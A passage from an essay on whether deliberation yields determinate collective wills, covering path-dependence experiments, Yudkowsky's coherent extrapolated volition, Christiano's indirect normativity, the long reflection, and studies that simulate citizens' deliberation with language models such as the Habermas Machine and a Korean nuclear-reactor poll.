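### Whether separate groups agree

The New Haven experiment happens to include a small test of path dependence, because the two halves discussed the issues in opposite orders. On revenue sharing they ended almost level, at 0.250 and 0.232, and in each half the voluntary agreement replaced state incentives as the majority's choice during the period when that half discussed that issue. On the airport they ended further apart, at 0.526 for the half that began with revenue sharing and 0.336 for the other. But they had also started apart, and the difference between their changes is about what chance would produce in groups of 68 and 64.

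This is mild evidence that the order did not matter much. But it covers only the order of two topics, and everyone met the same panel of officials on Sunday. Farrar and colleagues compared the two halves of the sample, but a better test would compare the sixteen small groups with one another. If final views differed between groups by more than chance assignment could explain, different discussions would have led similar people to different views.

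Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, ran a much larger test with parallel groups, which they call worlds. They randomly assigned 2,271 Democrats and Republicans to ten worlds and asked them, one after another, whether they agreed with twenty statements on unfamiliar subjects, such as robot lawyers and licensed jurors. In eight of the worlds, each person could see which party had so far been more likely to agree with a statement, and in the other two they could not.

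For 13 of the 20 statements, the party more in favour differed from world to world. For instance, Democrats favoured a statement about genetic information and Republicans opposed it in two worlds, while the reverse was true in two others. For a statement and two of the eight worlds picked at random, the chance that the parties had swapped sides was 49 per cent. Yet within each world, the gaps between the parties were more than twice as large as among people who had answered independently.

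Macy and colleagues also found that the answers of the first ten people in a world predicted how the parties would later line up (a correlation of 0.67) much better than the answers of people who had seen no party information (0.18). Adding up answers that people gave separately would therefore have poorly predicted what they would say once they could influence one another. In a second experiment, with 2,310 people, the researchers turned the survey into a game and had participants think about why a party might take a given position before stating their own. Social influence was weaker there, and the independent answers predicted the later alignment better (0.69) than the first ten people's answers did (0.42).

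None of these people discussed anything or heard any reasons. They saw the name of a party in red or blue, and the questions began with "As a Democrat" or "As a Republican". A defender of extrapolated will can fairly say that better conditions would remove the habit of following one's party, just as they would remove forgetting.

*The marginal majority effect* (Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) explains when an early lead of this kind lasts. Suppose people choose one after another between a mural and a fountain for the town square, and each can see which is ahead. If the two were level, 45 per cent would choose the mural and 55 per cent the fountain, so the difference in appeal, *d*, is 0.1. Suppose also that when the mural goes from just behind to just ahead, the share choosing it jumps by *M* = 0.2, from 35 to 55 per cent. Once the mural is ahead, most newcomers choose it, so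 it can stay ahead for good even though more people would choose the fountain if the two were level.

This can happen whenever *M* is greater than *d*. Gelastopoulos and colleagues prove that the chance of the less appealing option keeping a majority is then at least

2(*M* − *d*)(1 − *d*) / [(1 − *d*)(1 − *d* + *M*) + 2*M*],

which is about 13 per cent for the mural. Their model is a relative of the one for public forecasts, with the share of earlier choices in place of the announced figure. A lasting result is again a share that reproduces itself.

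They then re-examined three experiments with parallel groups. In Macy and colleagues' data, for 19 of the 20 statements, the party naturally less inclined to support the statement ended up supporting it more in at least one world. In another experiment, with seven questions mostly about taste, the less appealing option never won, even when the researchers gave it a false lead of about 110 votes to 10. Across all three experiments, the less appealing option won at least once on 28 of the 29 questions where *M* was greater than *d*, but on only 5 of the 26 where it was not.

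Parallel groups do not always diverge, and whether they do depends partly on how people learn what others think. Macy and colleagues told participants which party was ahead but not by how much, so a lead of one person had the same effect as a large one. In a discussion, people hear reasons as well as totals, so these experiments show that conformity can produce path dependence, but not that exchanging reasons would.

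In a Colorado experiment people did exchange reasons, but mostly with others who already agreed with them. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, had 63 citizens discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Some met in groups in Boulder, a mainly liberal city, and the others in Colorado Springs, a mainly conservative one. Afterwards, the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie (2006) report in a working paper that differences within the groups shrank while the division between the two cities grew.

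The two cities disagreed before anyone spoke, so the experiment does not show similar people reaching different views. But Democrats and Republicans moved slightly closer together in the mixed groups of the deliberative polls, which suggests that a Boulder liberal might have become less liberal in a mixed group. In *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019) used a statistical method that separates real changes of view from random variation in survey answers. The small groups in their large randomized experiment did not follow the Colorado pattern.

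Habermas could easily dismiss the Colorado groups, because a group of liberals from one city leaves out nearly everyone who would object. The result is therefore little evidence of where admissible discussions end. It is more of a warning to an extrapolator who models a person as growing up among similar people, as most people do.

### Changes a questionnaire cannot record

All these researchers measured change by asking people identically worded questions before and after deliberation, because otherwise they could not have compared the answers. But Habermas's claim is about the words in which people understand their needs, and a fixed questionnaire can entirely miss a change in those words.

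One of the 2019 questions asked whether the government should give every adult $1,000 a month. Ruth, who looks after her father, might answer 5 out of 10 because the money would help a little. After a weekend of discussion she might decide that what she does at home is work, and that she needs paid leave and a pension for it. She might still answer 5 when asked again about the $1,000. The researchers would record no change, although she now wants something she could not have described on Friday. Another participant might go from 4 to 8 only because she had learned how the scheme would be funded, without changing how she understands her needs.

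Participants can also interpret the same question differently in the two surveys. The 2023 poll asked how human-like a chatbot should be. Someone who took "human-like" to mean friendly in the first survey and deceptive in the second would lower her score without having changed her mind about friendliness or deception.

Farrar and colleagues recognize this distinction, suggesting that participants may either connect their views more closely to their existing interests or redefine those interests, sometimes by thinking more about the wider public. The New Haven responses may fit either description, because the questionnaire asked what "my town" should do with its taxes. A resident who had come to think of herself as belonging to a region would have had to express that by agreeing that her town should share. She would have given the same answer if she had merely worked out that her town would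 gain from sharing.

They also mention a way to tell whether people are seeing their existing interests more clearly or redefining them. In the first case, people's age, income and other circumstances should predict their views better after the discussion than before. In the second, these should predict their views less well. The test works for people who start to think about the public as a whole, but it can fail when a group discovers an interest of its own. If the women in a poll came to see their low pay as discrimination rather than bad luck, sex would predict views better than before, and the test would wrongly suggest that nobody had redefined their interests.

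Researchers who study the discussion itself, as Westwood did, get closer to showing whether it gives people new ways to describe what they need. But Westwood measured how well arguments were justified, and a well-justified argument may be an old one. In *How Deliberation Happens*, Niemeyer measures how far citizens reason together by checking whether people who agree about which considerations matter also agree about what to do. This shows whether they have connected their reasons to their conclusions, but they are still responding to considerations that the researchers wrote for them.

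Some laboratory experiments fix in advance the reasons that participants consider. In *Differentiation without Distancing*, eight people at a time sat in separate cubicles and considered where to build a leisure centre between two imaginary towns. The experimenters invented the issue so that nobody would know anything about it, and gave each participant three arguments. This is an excellent way to study how existing reasons spread through a group, but it leaves no room for remarks that nobody had thought of until someone else spoke. Those remarks seemed the most likely way for discussion to make an extrapolated will indeterminate.

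Researchers could test this directly by giving many groups from one population the same problem and asking each to describe, in its own words, what was wrong and what should happen. Coders who did not know which group wrote which account could then compare them. The coders would face a version of the difficulty the women in Ithaca had, because they would have to decide when two groups using different words were asking for the same thing.

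## How extrapolation proposals can respond

An AI that extrapolated many discussions would face the same difficulty as those coders, and it would then act on its answer. Yudkowsky expected some of this difficulty in 2004 and proposed rules for what the AI should do when the extrapolation gives no clear result.

### What coherent extrapolated volition already allows for

Yudkowsky hopes that extrapolating people who have grown up farther together will capture the influences that make them kinder. Other influences make people worse, so he lets the extrapolated people rule some of them out. For instance, the machine does not have to search for the most appealing trash-talk television show.

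CEV is only partly dialogical, because the people in the model never have to reach an agreement. The machine compares their wills from outside and looks for strong agreement among many of them that isn't countered by strong disagreement. Habermas wanted people to agree because they had given one another reasons, but people who grow up together, as CEV imagines, can also come to agree through imitation, affection or fatigue. Ruth might come to share her brother's view because he convinced her or because she was tired of quarrelling, and the machine would find the same agreement in both cases.

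Yudkowsky uses two measures besides spread, which is his measure of uncertainty. The first is muddle, or how much a person's will contradicts itself. For example, someone's will is muddled if she would refuse a banana if she got one but complain if she didn't get one. The second is distance, or how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated want to the person as she is now. The distance is long if she would find the want completely incomprehensible.

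In Coherent Extrapolated Volition, spread, muddle and distance all reduce what the machine may do. Where nobody can predict humanity's course, the machine should leave options open and wait for people to decide. If there is too much spread and muddle overall, it should call a programmer or shut down rather than guess. The proposal requires convergence before action because the machine would otherwise be choosing one of humanity's possible futures itself.

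He also wants the machine to accept a "no" more readily than a "yes". Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could follow. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill present lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. Preventing a narrow set of futures takes less influence than steering everybody into one.

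Within two days of writing these rules, Yudkowsky had doubts about including them in the machine's starting program. If changing the program required nearly everyone's agreement, people might be stuck with the programmers' first attempt. He came to think that the rules belonged mainly to a world people might choose to live in later.

### Modelling the discussion

The most direct reply to Habermas is to model the discussion itself. The best-known proposal of this kind is a form of indirect normativity, which the EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines as specifying an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. Christiano (2012) tried to state such a definition mathematically in *A formalization of indirect normativity*.

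He first records how a person responds to what she sees and hears, and takes the simplest model that fits the record. He then defines an imaginary environment in which the modelled person has unlimited computing power and as long as she needs to think. Her final output there determines what the AI should pursue. In a later reply on the forum page *What is paul-boxing?*, he calls this second step "explicit" extrapolation because it defines a person's values by what she would do in a favourable setting.

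Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* puts a similar idea in a formula. The value *U*(*w*) of a possible world *w* is how good I would judge *w* to be after an idealized process of reflection, and the AI should choose the action with the highest expected *U*. *U* is defined even if nobody completes the process. The blog post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares *U* to the number of primes below 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰, which is definite although nobody could count the primes.

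Christiano expected the modelled person to find company, although his proposal looks like a monological idealization because it starts with a single brain. In *formalizing value extrapolation*, a forum discussion of the proposal, he suggests that one of the first things she would do is create a community to work with, made up of copies of herself, models of other people, or people reconstructed from simulated worlds like Earth. Ruth might invite her brother and the night nurses, or only copies of herself. Participation therefore depends on whom the first participant decides to invite, whereas Habermas made everyone's participation a condition of the test.

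An exact definition does not make the result easy to predict. Defenders hope that the AI can reason about the process without running it and guess, for example, that a decent person would not end up recommending torture. One participant in *formalizing value extrapolation* tests this hope with a variation in which the programmers give the AI only a cryptographic hash of the brain data, a short code that can be reversed only by trying an astronomical number of possibilities. The definition of *U* is still exact, because the imaginary computer can try them all, but the AI can't learn from the definition alone that *U* gives torture a low value.

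Like the determinist's reply, the procedure removes indeterminacy only by fixing every detail, and other reasonable specifications might produce different outputs. Another participant in the same discussion warns that the person's early choices about her environment could affect all her later ones. The person might also grow resentful, or put off the task forever because she had found more pleasant things to do. Christiano himself mentions that she would probably realize she was hypothetical, and that in her place he would change his views on how much hypothetical people matter. The procedure would then change one of the values it was supposed to find. He considered the proposal the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, but he did not think it was an adequate solution.

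A detailed simulation might also be a person, with feelings and a claim to decent treatment. Yudkowsky considers forbidding the machine to create conscious simulations, but worries that this might bias its forecasts or stop it from working out what people would decide about which simulations are conscious. Such a ban is a particular problem for simulating discussions of need, because people in them report how they feel. A simulated Ruth who has never felt tired may not accurately predict what a tired Ruth would say. Researchers have begun to test how well language models predict real discussions, but someone would still have to choose the settings of even a perfect model.

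### What a modelled discussion must fix

In Habermas's rules, anyone may speak and nobody may use force. A programmer who wanted to run such a discussion would have to specify a good deal more:

- Who takes part. Yudkowsky points out that a baby of six months does not yet want to become an adult human being. If the machine extrapolated each baby alone, it might lead her somewhere else entirely. He concludes that choosing to extrapolate people one by one is already a moral choice.
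- At what stage of their lives they take part. A woman of thirty and the same woman at eighty may reason equally well and want different things.
- In which language they talk. In the English of 1974, the women at Cornell would have started without the term "sexual harassment". In the English of 1976, they would have started with it.
- Who speaks when, and who hears it.
- What counts as manipulation. Habermas thought that a novel could give people words for what they feel, while Carlsmith imagined a novel that turns altruists into egoists without a single false statement. The programmer needs a rule for both books.
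- When the discussion stops, and what happens if people still disagree.

The last of these can matter more than any argument. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's model of bargaining between moral views, each participant has an equal chance of becoming dictator if talks fail. A note that Yudkowsky added to Arbital's summary in 2023 credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing a problem with this rule when one participant in a hundred sincerely wants to create a hell for everybody else. Suppose each of the others would make a heaven worth 1 to the rest, and the hell is worth −100. If talks fail, an ordinary participant can expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is worse than nothing. The 99 would give up almost everything to avoid this, so the hundredth could take nearly the whole future without persuading anyone. Yudkowsky agrees that this is reason enough to reject the rule.

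Less extreme settings can also decide the result. One of Yudkowsky's ways of improving a person before asking what she wants is to see what her opinion would be after she had grown up for fifty more years. Suppose Ruth's town has a hundred adults and enough money for either night nurses, who would let carers sleep, or a residential home. After the adults discuss the choice freely as they are now, the 60 who are under fifty want the nurses, because they hope to keep their parents close and also keep their jobs. The 40 older people want the home, because they dread being a burden on their children. A 60 to 40 split is not strong agreement, so the machine leaves the choice to the town.

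Now suppose the programmers give everyone fifty more years, and everyone, now past fifty, has come to share the older people's dread. They all want the home, so the machine builds it. The rules of the discussion are the same, and nobody has lied or made a mistake in reasoning.

A programmer could defend the fifty-year setting by arguing that older people have more experience, since they have also been young. But the dread of being a burden may come from age rather than knowledge, and Ruth at forty-five doesn't have to regard it as wisdom. We can't determine which age should count from facts about what people want at each age, so whoever chose the setting made a value judgement for the whole town, perhaps without noticing.

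CEV partly answers this problem by extrapolating people's wills as they themselves would wish. Once the machine has a first version of the townspeople, it can ask them whether they want the extra fifty years. But it needs some settings to produce that first version, and Yudkowsky accepts that different starting points may lead to different outcomes, each approved of by the extrapolated people who reach it. He would be content with any outcome that was a nice place to live. To limit the programmers' influence, he would allow them about three attempts at a definition, which he counts as 1.6 bits of influence over the future (log₂ 3). That measure is not very reassuring, because choosing between the townspeople as they are now and the same people fifty years older takes only one bit, and that choice decides what the town gets.

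### Acting only on what every discussion would support

A more cautious designer could vary the settings instead of choosing them, run many admissible discussions, and have the machine act only on the wants that appear at the end of every one and so are settled in advance. Arbital applies a similar idea to differences between people. Nearly everybody would want a machine to stop an AI from turning them into paperclips, but they might want many different pizza toppings, so a friendly AI should stop the other AI without interfering in people's choice of toppings.

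Relying only on results that every admissible discussion would reach is the best response to the indeterminacy problem, because the machine no longer has to pick one result where several are possible. But it makes prediction harder, because the designer has to know about every admissible discussion and can run only a sample. If one discussion in a hundred would end differently from the rest, the chance that 300 random runs would all miss it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. So 300 unanimous runs are good evidence that exceptions are rarer than one in a hundred, but not that there are none. They also provide no evidence about settings she never thought of varying.

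Doing nothing can be a poor way to respect people who disagree. If Ruth's town ends up wanting night nurses in a third of the discussions, a residential home in another third and a wage for carers in the rest, the machine finds no specific plan in common. It then leaves Ruth alone with her father, which the town rejected in every discussion.

Arbital has a sensible suggestion for such cases. If two people ask for juice and no kind suits both, you should bring one that one of them likes and the other doesn't much mind, and toss a coin if you have to. Every discussion about Ruth's town might similarly end in approval of drawing lots among the three plans. The discussions would then share that result, but someone has to check for it, and someone has to decide which plans go into the draw.

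Designers may also be tempted to adjust the definition until people agree. If an extrapolation finds no agreement anywhere, Arbital recommends rethinking it, because it is probably a silly way to interpret people's wills. Yudkowsky would let the machine search a little for a version that makes people's wills cohere, mainly by varying how far it extrapolates them. In Ruth's town, that search would pass over the townspeople as they are now, because they disagree, and settle on the same people fifty years older. Their agreement would partly be a product of the search. Yudkowsky also wants a person he calls a Last Judge to review the final result and be able to refuse it. This might catch a horrible outcome, but probably not one like a residential home.

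The method is therefore most useful for prohibitions. Yudkowsky compares what he wants to emergency first aid, and he thinks people's wills are most likely to converge on the most obviously necessary measures.

### Letting people talk first

He hoped that CEV would give humanity "a breathing space to grow up". In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord suggests such a period, which he calls the long reflection. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophes that would end its future, and then spend a long time working out what future it wants. People could act before finishing the reflection, but they should be confident about their broad aims before taking any large irreversible step. William MacAskill defends the idea in *What We Owe the Future* (2022).

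Nobody has to predict where the discussion will end, because people hold it themselves. This also largely solves the authority problem, at least for those who can take part. If several results were possible, people will have created a common will rather than discovered one. That may not be a great loss. Yudkowsky thinks it unlikely that there is a single theory of morality that everyone would discover, and expects that people will have to decide on an answer.

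The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that stopping everyone from making irreversible changes for so long would take something like a powerful world government, which might end up preventing change permanently. MacAskill acknowledges part of this difficulty, describing a paradox in which people may have to lock in some institutions to stop anyone from locking in everything else.

It is also hard to say what keeping options open requires. Suppose a language has ten elderly speakers left. If nobody acts, it will die and can't be brought back. If the government makes children learn it, they can't get back the years they might have spent on something else. Whoever enforces the pause has to judge which losses count. And the harm from waiting falls mostly on people who are badly off under present arrangements, such as Ruth, who needs to sleep this year.

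A real discussion can also be a bad one, as in the meeting where three landlords did most of the talking. A few people could dominate a long reflection in the same way for centuries. More time gives the others more chances to notice this, but does not guarantee that they can do anything about it.

### Giving forecasts to people who are still talking

A forecaster could instead tell people where she thinks their discussion is going and let them respond. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) provides much of what this would need. It treats a person's will as her final considered judgement about possible futures, the one that determines what she does, and deliberation as the period in which her preferences are still changing.

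They represent the will of humanity as a table with a row for each person and a column for each item, such as a wish, a principle or a video about a possible future. The entry *w*ᵢⱼ shows how well item *j* fits the will of person *i*. They do not expect anyone to complete the table. If each person added one item and then spent a year doing nothing but responding to items, at ten seconds each, only 0.04 per cent of the table would be filled. The entries would also change as people learned and grew older.

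Software therefore has to estimate most of the entries. In Konya and colleagues' example, someone who agrees that dogs are man's best friend and that nobody should harm people's friends would probably also agree that nobody should harm dogs. They also note that language models can write new items. Suppose such a model predicts that Ruth would want paid leave after talking with other carers. The software can show her paid leave as a new item, along with the other carers' reasons. If she rejects it, her answer replaces the prediction.

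Habermas wanted theorists to treat a simulated discourse in much the same way. The method eases the prediction problem because people can correct errors, so errors matter less than in the other procedures. It also respects people's authority better than acting on the forecast would. It helps less with indeterminacy, because Ruth might also have accepted a different suggestion if the software had shown her it first.

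A forecast can also bring about the result it predicts, as in the models of public forecasts discussed earlier. Yudkowsky further worries that a CEV would harm people if it argued with them or even displayed its reasoning, because they would stop inventing their own philosophies. If they came to settle every hard question by consulting their extrapolated wills, an accurate extrapolation would yield no answer, because the people it modeled would know no other way to settle the question.

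The forecaster can reduce both dangers by showing people several possible endings, with the arguments that led to each, but she still has to select the endings. Konya and colleagues observe that even with a few hundred participants, nobody has time to respond to everything the others say, so a moderator or a program has to decide what each person sees. A real discussion of this size needs some of the same settings as a simulated one, but its participants can notice them and complain.

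### Giving up preferences as the target

All these procedures try to find out what people would want. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is the wrong aim, because people construct their preferences from reasons and values and may have no single scale for weighing those values against one another. Researchers who try to match an AI to someone's preferences often assume that those preferences are complete, unchanging and independent of context and of other people, all of which Habermas would have rejected.

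They propose that an AI should follow standards suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the role should negotiate those standards. The people who use a care assistant, for example, might agree that it must not report Ruth's complaints to her brother, must not recommend a residential home because the assistant's maker owns one, and must help her compare her options when she asks. Ruth can hold the assistant to these rules even if nobody knows what she would want after an ideal discussion. If she comes to understand her needs differently next year, the rules may still serve her well.

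This avoids much of the prediction and indeterminacy problems, since the assistant doesn't need a final account of Ruth's will. The negotiation could also give its rules real authority. But it is itself a discussion, so its result may depend on who takes part and what terms they use. If carers negotiate before anybody has thought of what they do as work, they may not ask the assistant to keep a record of their hours. Negotiators can correct this later if they agree on how to reopen the rules. If a developer skips the negotiation and works out what the stakeholders would have agreed to, all three problems return.

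Standards for existing roles also provide little guidance for a machine that could reshape the world, because no society has had to negotiate such a role. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply, in effect, that nobody should aim to build one system that serves the preferences of all humanity. Arbital's position is fairly close to theirs. Its summary recommends that the first very advanced AI carry out only limited tasks, and treats CEV as something people could agree in advance to attempt later, when they are safer. The two positions differ mainly on whether anyone should attempt CEV at all.

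The table compares the five responses. Several can be combined, for instance by letting a machine act on shared prohibitions while people discuss everything else.

| Response | Prediction problem | Indeterminacy problem | Authority problem | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model the discussion | Meets it only if the model is accurate | Removes it by fixing every detail | Leaves it open | Designers make value choices in the settings, and the simulations may be people |
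| Act only on results common to all admissible discussions | Makes it harder, since one forecast is not enough | Meets it | Eases it, mostly for prohibitions | Often leaves in place arrangements that every discussion would reject |
| Let people talk first | Avoids it | Accepts it, since people create one result among several | Largely meets it for those who take part | Delay, and the power needed to prevent irreversible steps |
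| Give forecasts to people who are still talking | Eases it, since people can correct errors | Leaves it open | Eases it, if people are free to reject the forecast | Forecasts may steer people or replace their own thinking |
| Negotiate standards for roles instead of seeking preferences | Largely avoids it | Avoids it for a person's final will, but not for the negotiation | Meets it as far as the negotiation is fair | Gives little guidance for a machine that could reshape the world |

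## Experiments that simulate deliberation with language models

Three of these responses (modelling the discussion, acting on what many discussions have in common, and giving people forecasts) depend on a model that argues roughly as people do. Dietrich and List's model cannot do this, because a theorist has to list every reason beforehand. A language model can at least produce reasons that nobody gave it. Since 2024 researchers have used language models to imitate several parts of a deliberation, and their studies differ in how much they leave to real people.

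### Predicting which statement people will accept

In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the Habermas Machine, which helps a small group write a statement that its members can endorse. Each member first writes her opinion on a question. One language model then drafts perhaps 32 group statements, and a second model predicts from each member's opinion how she would rank them. The machine picks a winner from the predicted rankings, a procedure that *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes as a simulated election. The members then criticize the winning draft in writing, and the machine uses their criticisms to revise it.

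The second model does much the same job as the software that would fill in Konya and colleagues' table of how well each item fits each person's will. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the machine infers people's support for a statement, whereas other systems collect it from people directly.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) reports that more than 5,700 people took part in the evaluations, and about 56 per cent preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) reports that Tessler's team also tried the machine in a citizens' assembly, where people's own views moved towards a common position.

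But the machine predicts only which draft Ruth would like, given the opinion she has already written. The real Ruth then replies. If the draft calls her nights with her father "unpaid work", and she decides that this is exactly what they are, the machine doesn't have to predict that change, because her criticism of the draft will show it.

The participants also never read one another's opinions or criticisms. Kate Harps came to see her past differently when she heard other women describe theirs. In the Habermas Machine, she would have read only the parts of their stories that the draft repeated.

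The philosopher Alessandro Volpe accepts that artificial intelligence can help people deliberate, but in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* he questions the kind of agreement that a consensus generator produces. In Zaghouani's summary, Volpe argues that Habermas saw consensus as a precondition of discourse, something people must assume is possible in order to argue in earnest, and did not want deliberation organized around reaching it. A machine that searches for the most acceptable wording turns this assumption into a goal. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, adds that the machine gives humans a secondary role.

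A related worry, which is easier to test, is that people may agree on a statement while understanding it differently. Two people in Ruth's town might both endorse "families deserve more support", one thinking of night nurses and the other of a residential home. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, argues that people's rankings cannot show whether they reasoned their way to common ground or the machine produced wording that suited everybody. The change in people's own views suggests that wording is not the whole explanation, but it does not show that they changed their minds because of one another's reasons.

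### Agents that stand in for individuals

Members of the same team then trained models to write, in a participant's place, the criticism that person would make of a draft (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, 2025). They had records of 1,662 sessions with 2,290 people in Britain, in groups of three to five. The model received the question, the person's written opinion and the draft. The researchers tested it on 462 people whose sessions they had kept out of the training.

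Under the paper's definition, a digital representative represents a person well if putting it in her place leaves everyone's expected satisfaction with the final statement about the same, even if it doesn't use her exact words. The full definition requires this to hold in the worst case across a range of ways to run the discussion, which resembles asking what happens in every admissible discussion. The experiment used only one way, the Habermas Machine's.

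The trained models did well by this standard. When they supplied the criticisms for a whole group, predicted satisfaction with the revised statement fell little or not at all, while criticisms from untrained versions of the same models lowered it significantly. This is the most favourable result so far for simulating individuals.

The experiment covers a fairly easy case. In one session, a participant supported a wealth tax but warned that rich people would leave the country if the tax was too severe. The larger trained model wrote nearly the same thing. The participant had begun the warning with "as I said earlier", so the model had probably read the point in the original opinion and needed only to repeat it. The smaller model only agreed with the draft and praised it for capturing the nuances. Another model, not the participants, judged how satisfied people would be.

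The definition also doesn't require a representative to get the person's reasons right, which matters to an extrapolator. If Ruth would have objected that carers need pensions, but her representative asks for more day centres, the statements revised in response to each objection might please everyone equally. The representative would then count as good even though it got her reason wrong.

Jarrett and colleagues noticed that the mediator tended to ignore criticisms that differed from the others. That is a sensible way to find common ground, but the first person to describe a familiar problem in a new way will often make such a criticism. Minorities fared somewhat better in the original tests, where their written opinions noticeably influenced the winning statements.

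*Habermolt* (2026) describes a later system that gives more of the work to agents and more control to their users. Each user has an agent that can write a group statement if it judges that an important position is missing. The agents rank the statements, and the system uses the rankings to find the most agreeable one. Users can edit or withdraw their agent's writing, and the system then counts again. If Ruth's agent misrepresents her, she can correct it, but she has to notice the mistake first.

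### Simulated citizens who only vote

Other researchers have used simulated citizens to change what a language model prefers. For each of several thousand questions, they gave a large model six profiles based on American census data and had it choose between two outcomes in the role of each person. They then trained a smaller model to match the six votes. On questions it had not been trained on, the smaller model's agreement with the majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent.

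The experiment is a simulated opinion poll, although the researchers call the six profiles a citizens' assembly. Each profile answers the question once, without hearing what the others think, and a program counts the votes. The votes therefore gave the model the choices the profiles would make before any discussion. If the six had been women at Cornell in 1974, their answers would have shown that they wanted their bosses to stop, and probably nothing about new laws.

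### Debates in which agents could not hear one another

The most careful test of a simulated discussion comes from South Korea. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for a simulation to stand in for a public. The simulated people must start with roughly the public's opinions, and they must influence one another through what they say.

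The researchers asked a language model to answer eight questions as each of 640 personas, which were profiles of invented Koreans with an age, a region, an education, a job and a short life story. The questions came from national surveys and offered two positions each. One was whether the government should help parents mainly by promoting flexible work or by raising the limit on parental leave payments. Flexible work was the choice of 61 per cent of the people surveyed and practically all of the personas.

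Across all eight questions, the main model, GPT-6-sol, missed the public's answer by 31 percentage points on average, and the other five models missed it by 23 to 31. The life stories did not reduce the error, which averaged 30 points when the personas had only a sex, age, education and region. The personas were also too much alike. On the original survey questions, two real people of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair of options 4 to 8 per cent of the time, while two personas matched in the same way did so 46 or 47 per cent of the time.

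Jang and colleagues ran debates among six agents, three on each side of a question. Each agent spoke once per round for three rounds, after reading everything said so far. Before each debate and after every round, the researchers asked each agent which position it was closer to and kept the answers out of the conversation.

The transcripts look like deliberation. Between 35 and 50 per cent of agents changed sides, the number of reasons each agent gave nearly doubled, and by the last round agents were replying to one another in almost every turn.

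Jang and colleagues then ran the same agents in a "sealed monologue", in which each agent still spoke three times but saw only its own earlier turns. In five of the six models, the rooms ended, on average, within half an agent in six of where they had ended after a debate. Most of the change in the agents' answers should have disappeared if hearing the others had caused it. On whether to put the environment or economic growth first, an average of 5.7 agents out of six chose the environment in both conditions.

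The other agents had a small effect. A room's final count differed more between a debate and a monologue than between two runs of the monologue, by about 0.3 agents for GPT-6-sol. Most of this came from the one question on which its personas were really divided, whether to protect the environment by stricter enforcement or by voluntary efforts. So the other agents sometimes changed a room's final count, but these changes largely cancelled out in the average.

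Asking the agents again without having them speak changed 16 per cent of GPT-6-sol's answers and left the rooms near an even split. The agents therefore seem to have moved mainly because of their own writing. In another version, Jang and colleagues first told each agent, in one line, which side it supported. Hardly any GPT-6-sol agents then changed sides, and far fewer agents did so in every other model. When the researchers hid an agent's own turns from it before asking for its position, some of the movement returned.

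This is a problem for anyone who treats agreement among many simulated discussions as a sign that what a person wants is settled in advance. On six of seven questions, the discussions reached similar final positions whether all, half or none of the agents had started on a given side. A designer might take this as strong evidence that every admissible discussion leads to the same view.

The results on support for families show why she should not. After the debates, almost no GPT-6-sol agents preferred tax benefits to cash allowances, and the result was the same after the monologues. In the national survey, 56 per cent preferred tax benefits. Since 89 per cent of the personas had preferred allowances before anyone spoke, their agreement more likely reflects the model's own leaning than the force of the arguments, although Koreans might also come to prefer allowances if they discussed the matter.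 Amir Taubenfeld and colleagues found in 2024 that simulated partisans drift towards the underlying model's view, whichever side they have to play.

The results also do not show that real people would reach the same views without talking to one another. To test that, researchers would have to compare the views of people who each wrote three speeches alone with the views of people who had talked.

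### The Shin-Kori poll, real and simulated

Jang and colleagues also compared the agents with a real discussion. In 2017 the South Korean government paused work on two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, during a deliberative poll on whether to resume it. The organizers surveyed participants before they received any information, after presentations and study materials, and after a three-day session.

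Jang and colleagues built 498 agents for each model from the first survey's records, choosing respondents so that the group matched the panel in sex, age and initial opinions. They gave each agent its respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not their opinion about the reactors. Each agent answered the survey, read a short summary of each side's case, answered again, and debated for three rounds in a group of six. The table shows the percentage who favored resuming construction among those who chose a side.

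| | Before information | After information | After discussion | After monologue instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

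The panel recommended resuming construction. All six simulations ended with a majority for halting it, although GPT-4.1-mini's was very small. Two models came close to the panel after the information stage, but only because their support for resuming had fallen while the panel's had risen. A forecast that support would stay at its level in the first survey would have missed the final result by 2.2 points, while the simulated debates missed it by 10 to 29 points.

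The agents were better at identifying which of two groups in the real survey, such as men and women or supporters of different parties, was keener on the reactors. Where the groups differed by more than five points at the start, each model was right in at least 17 of 21 comparisons, and two models were right in all 21.

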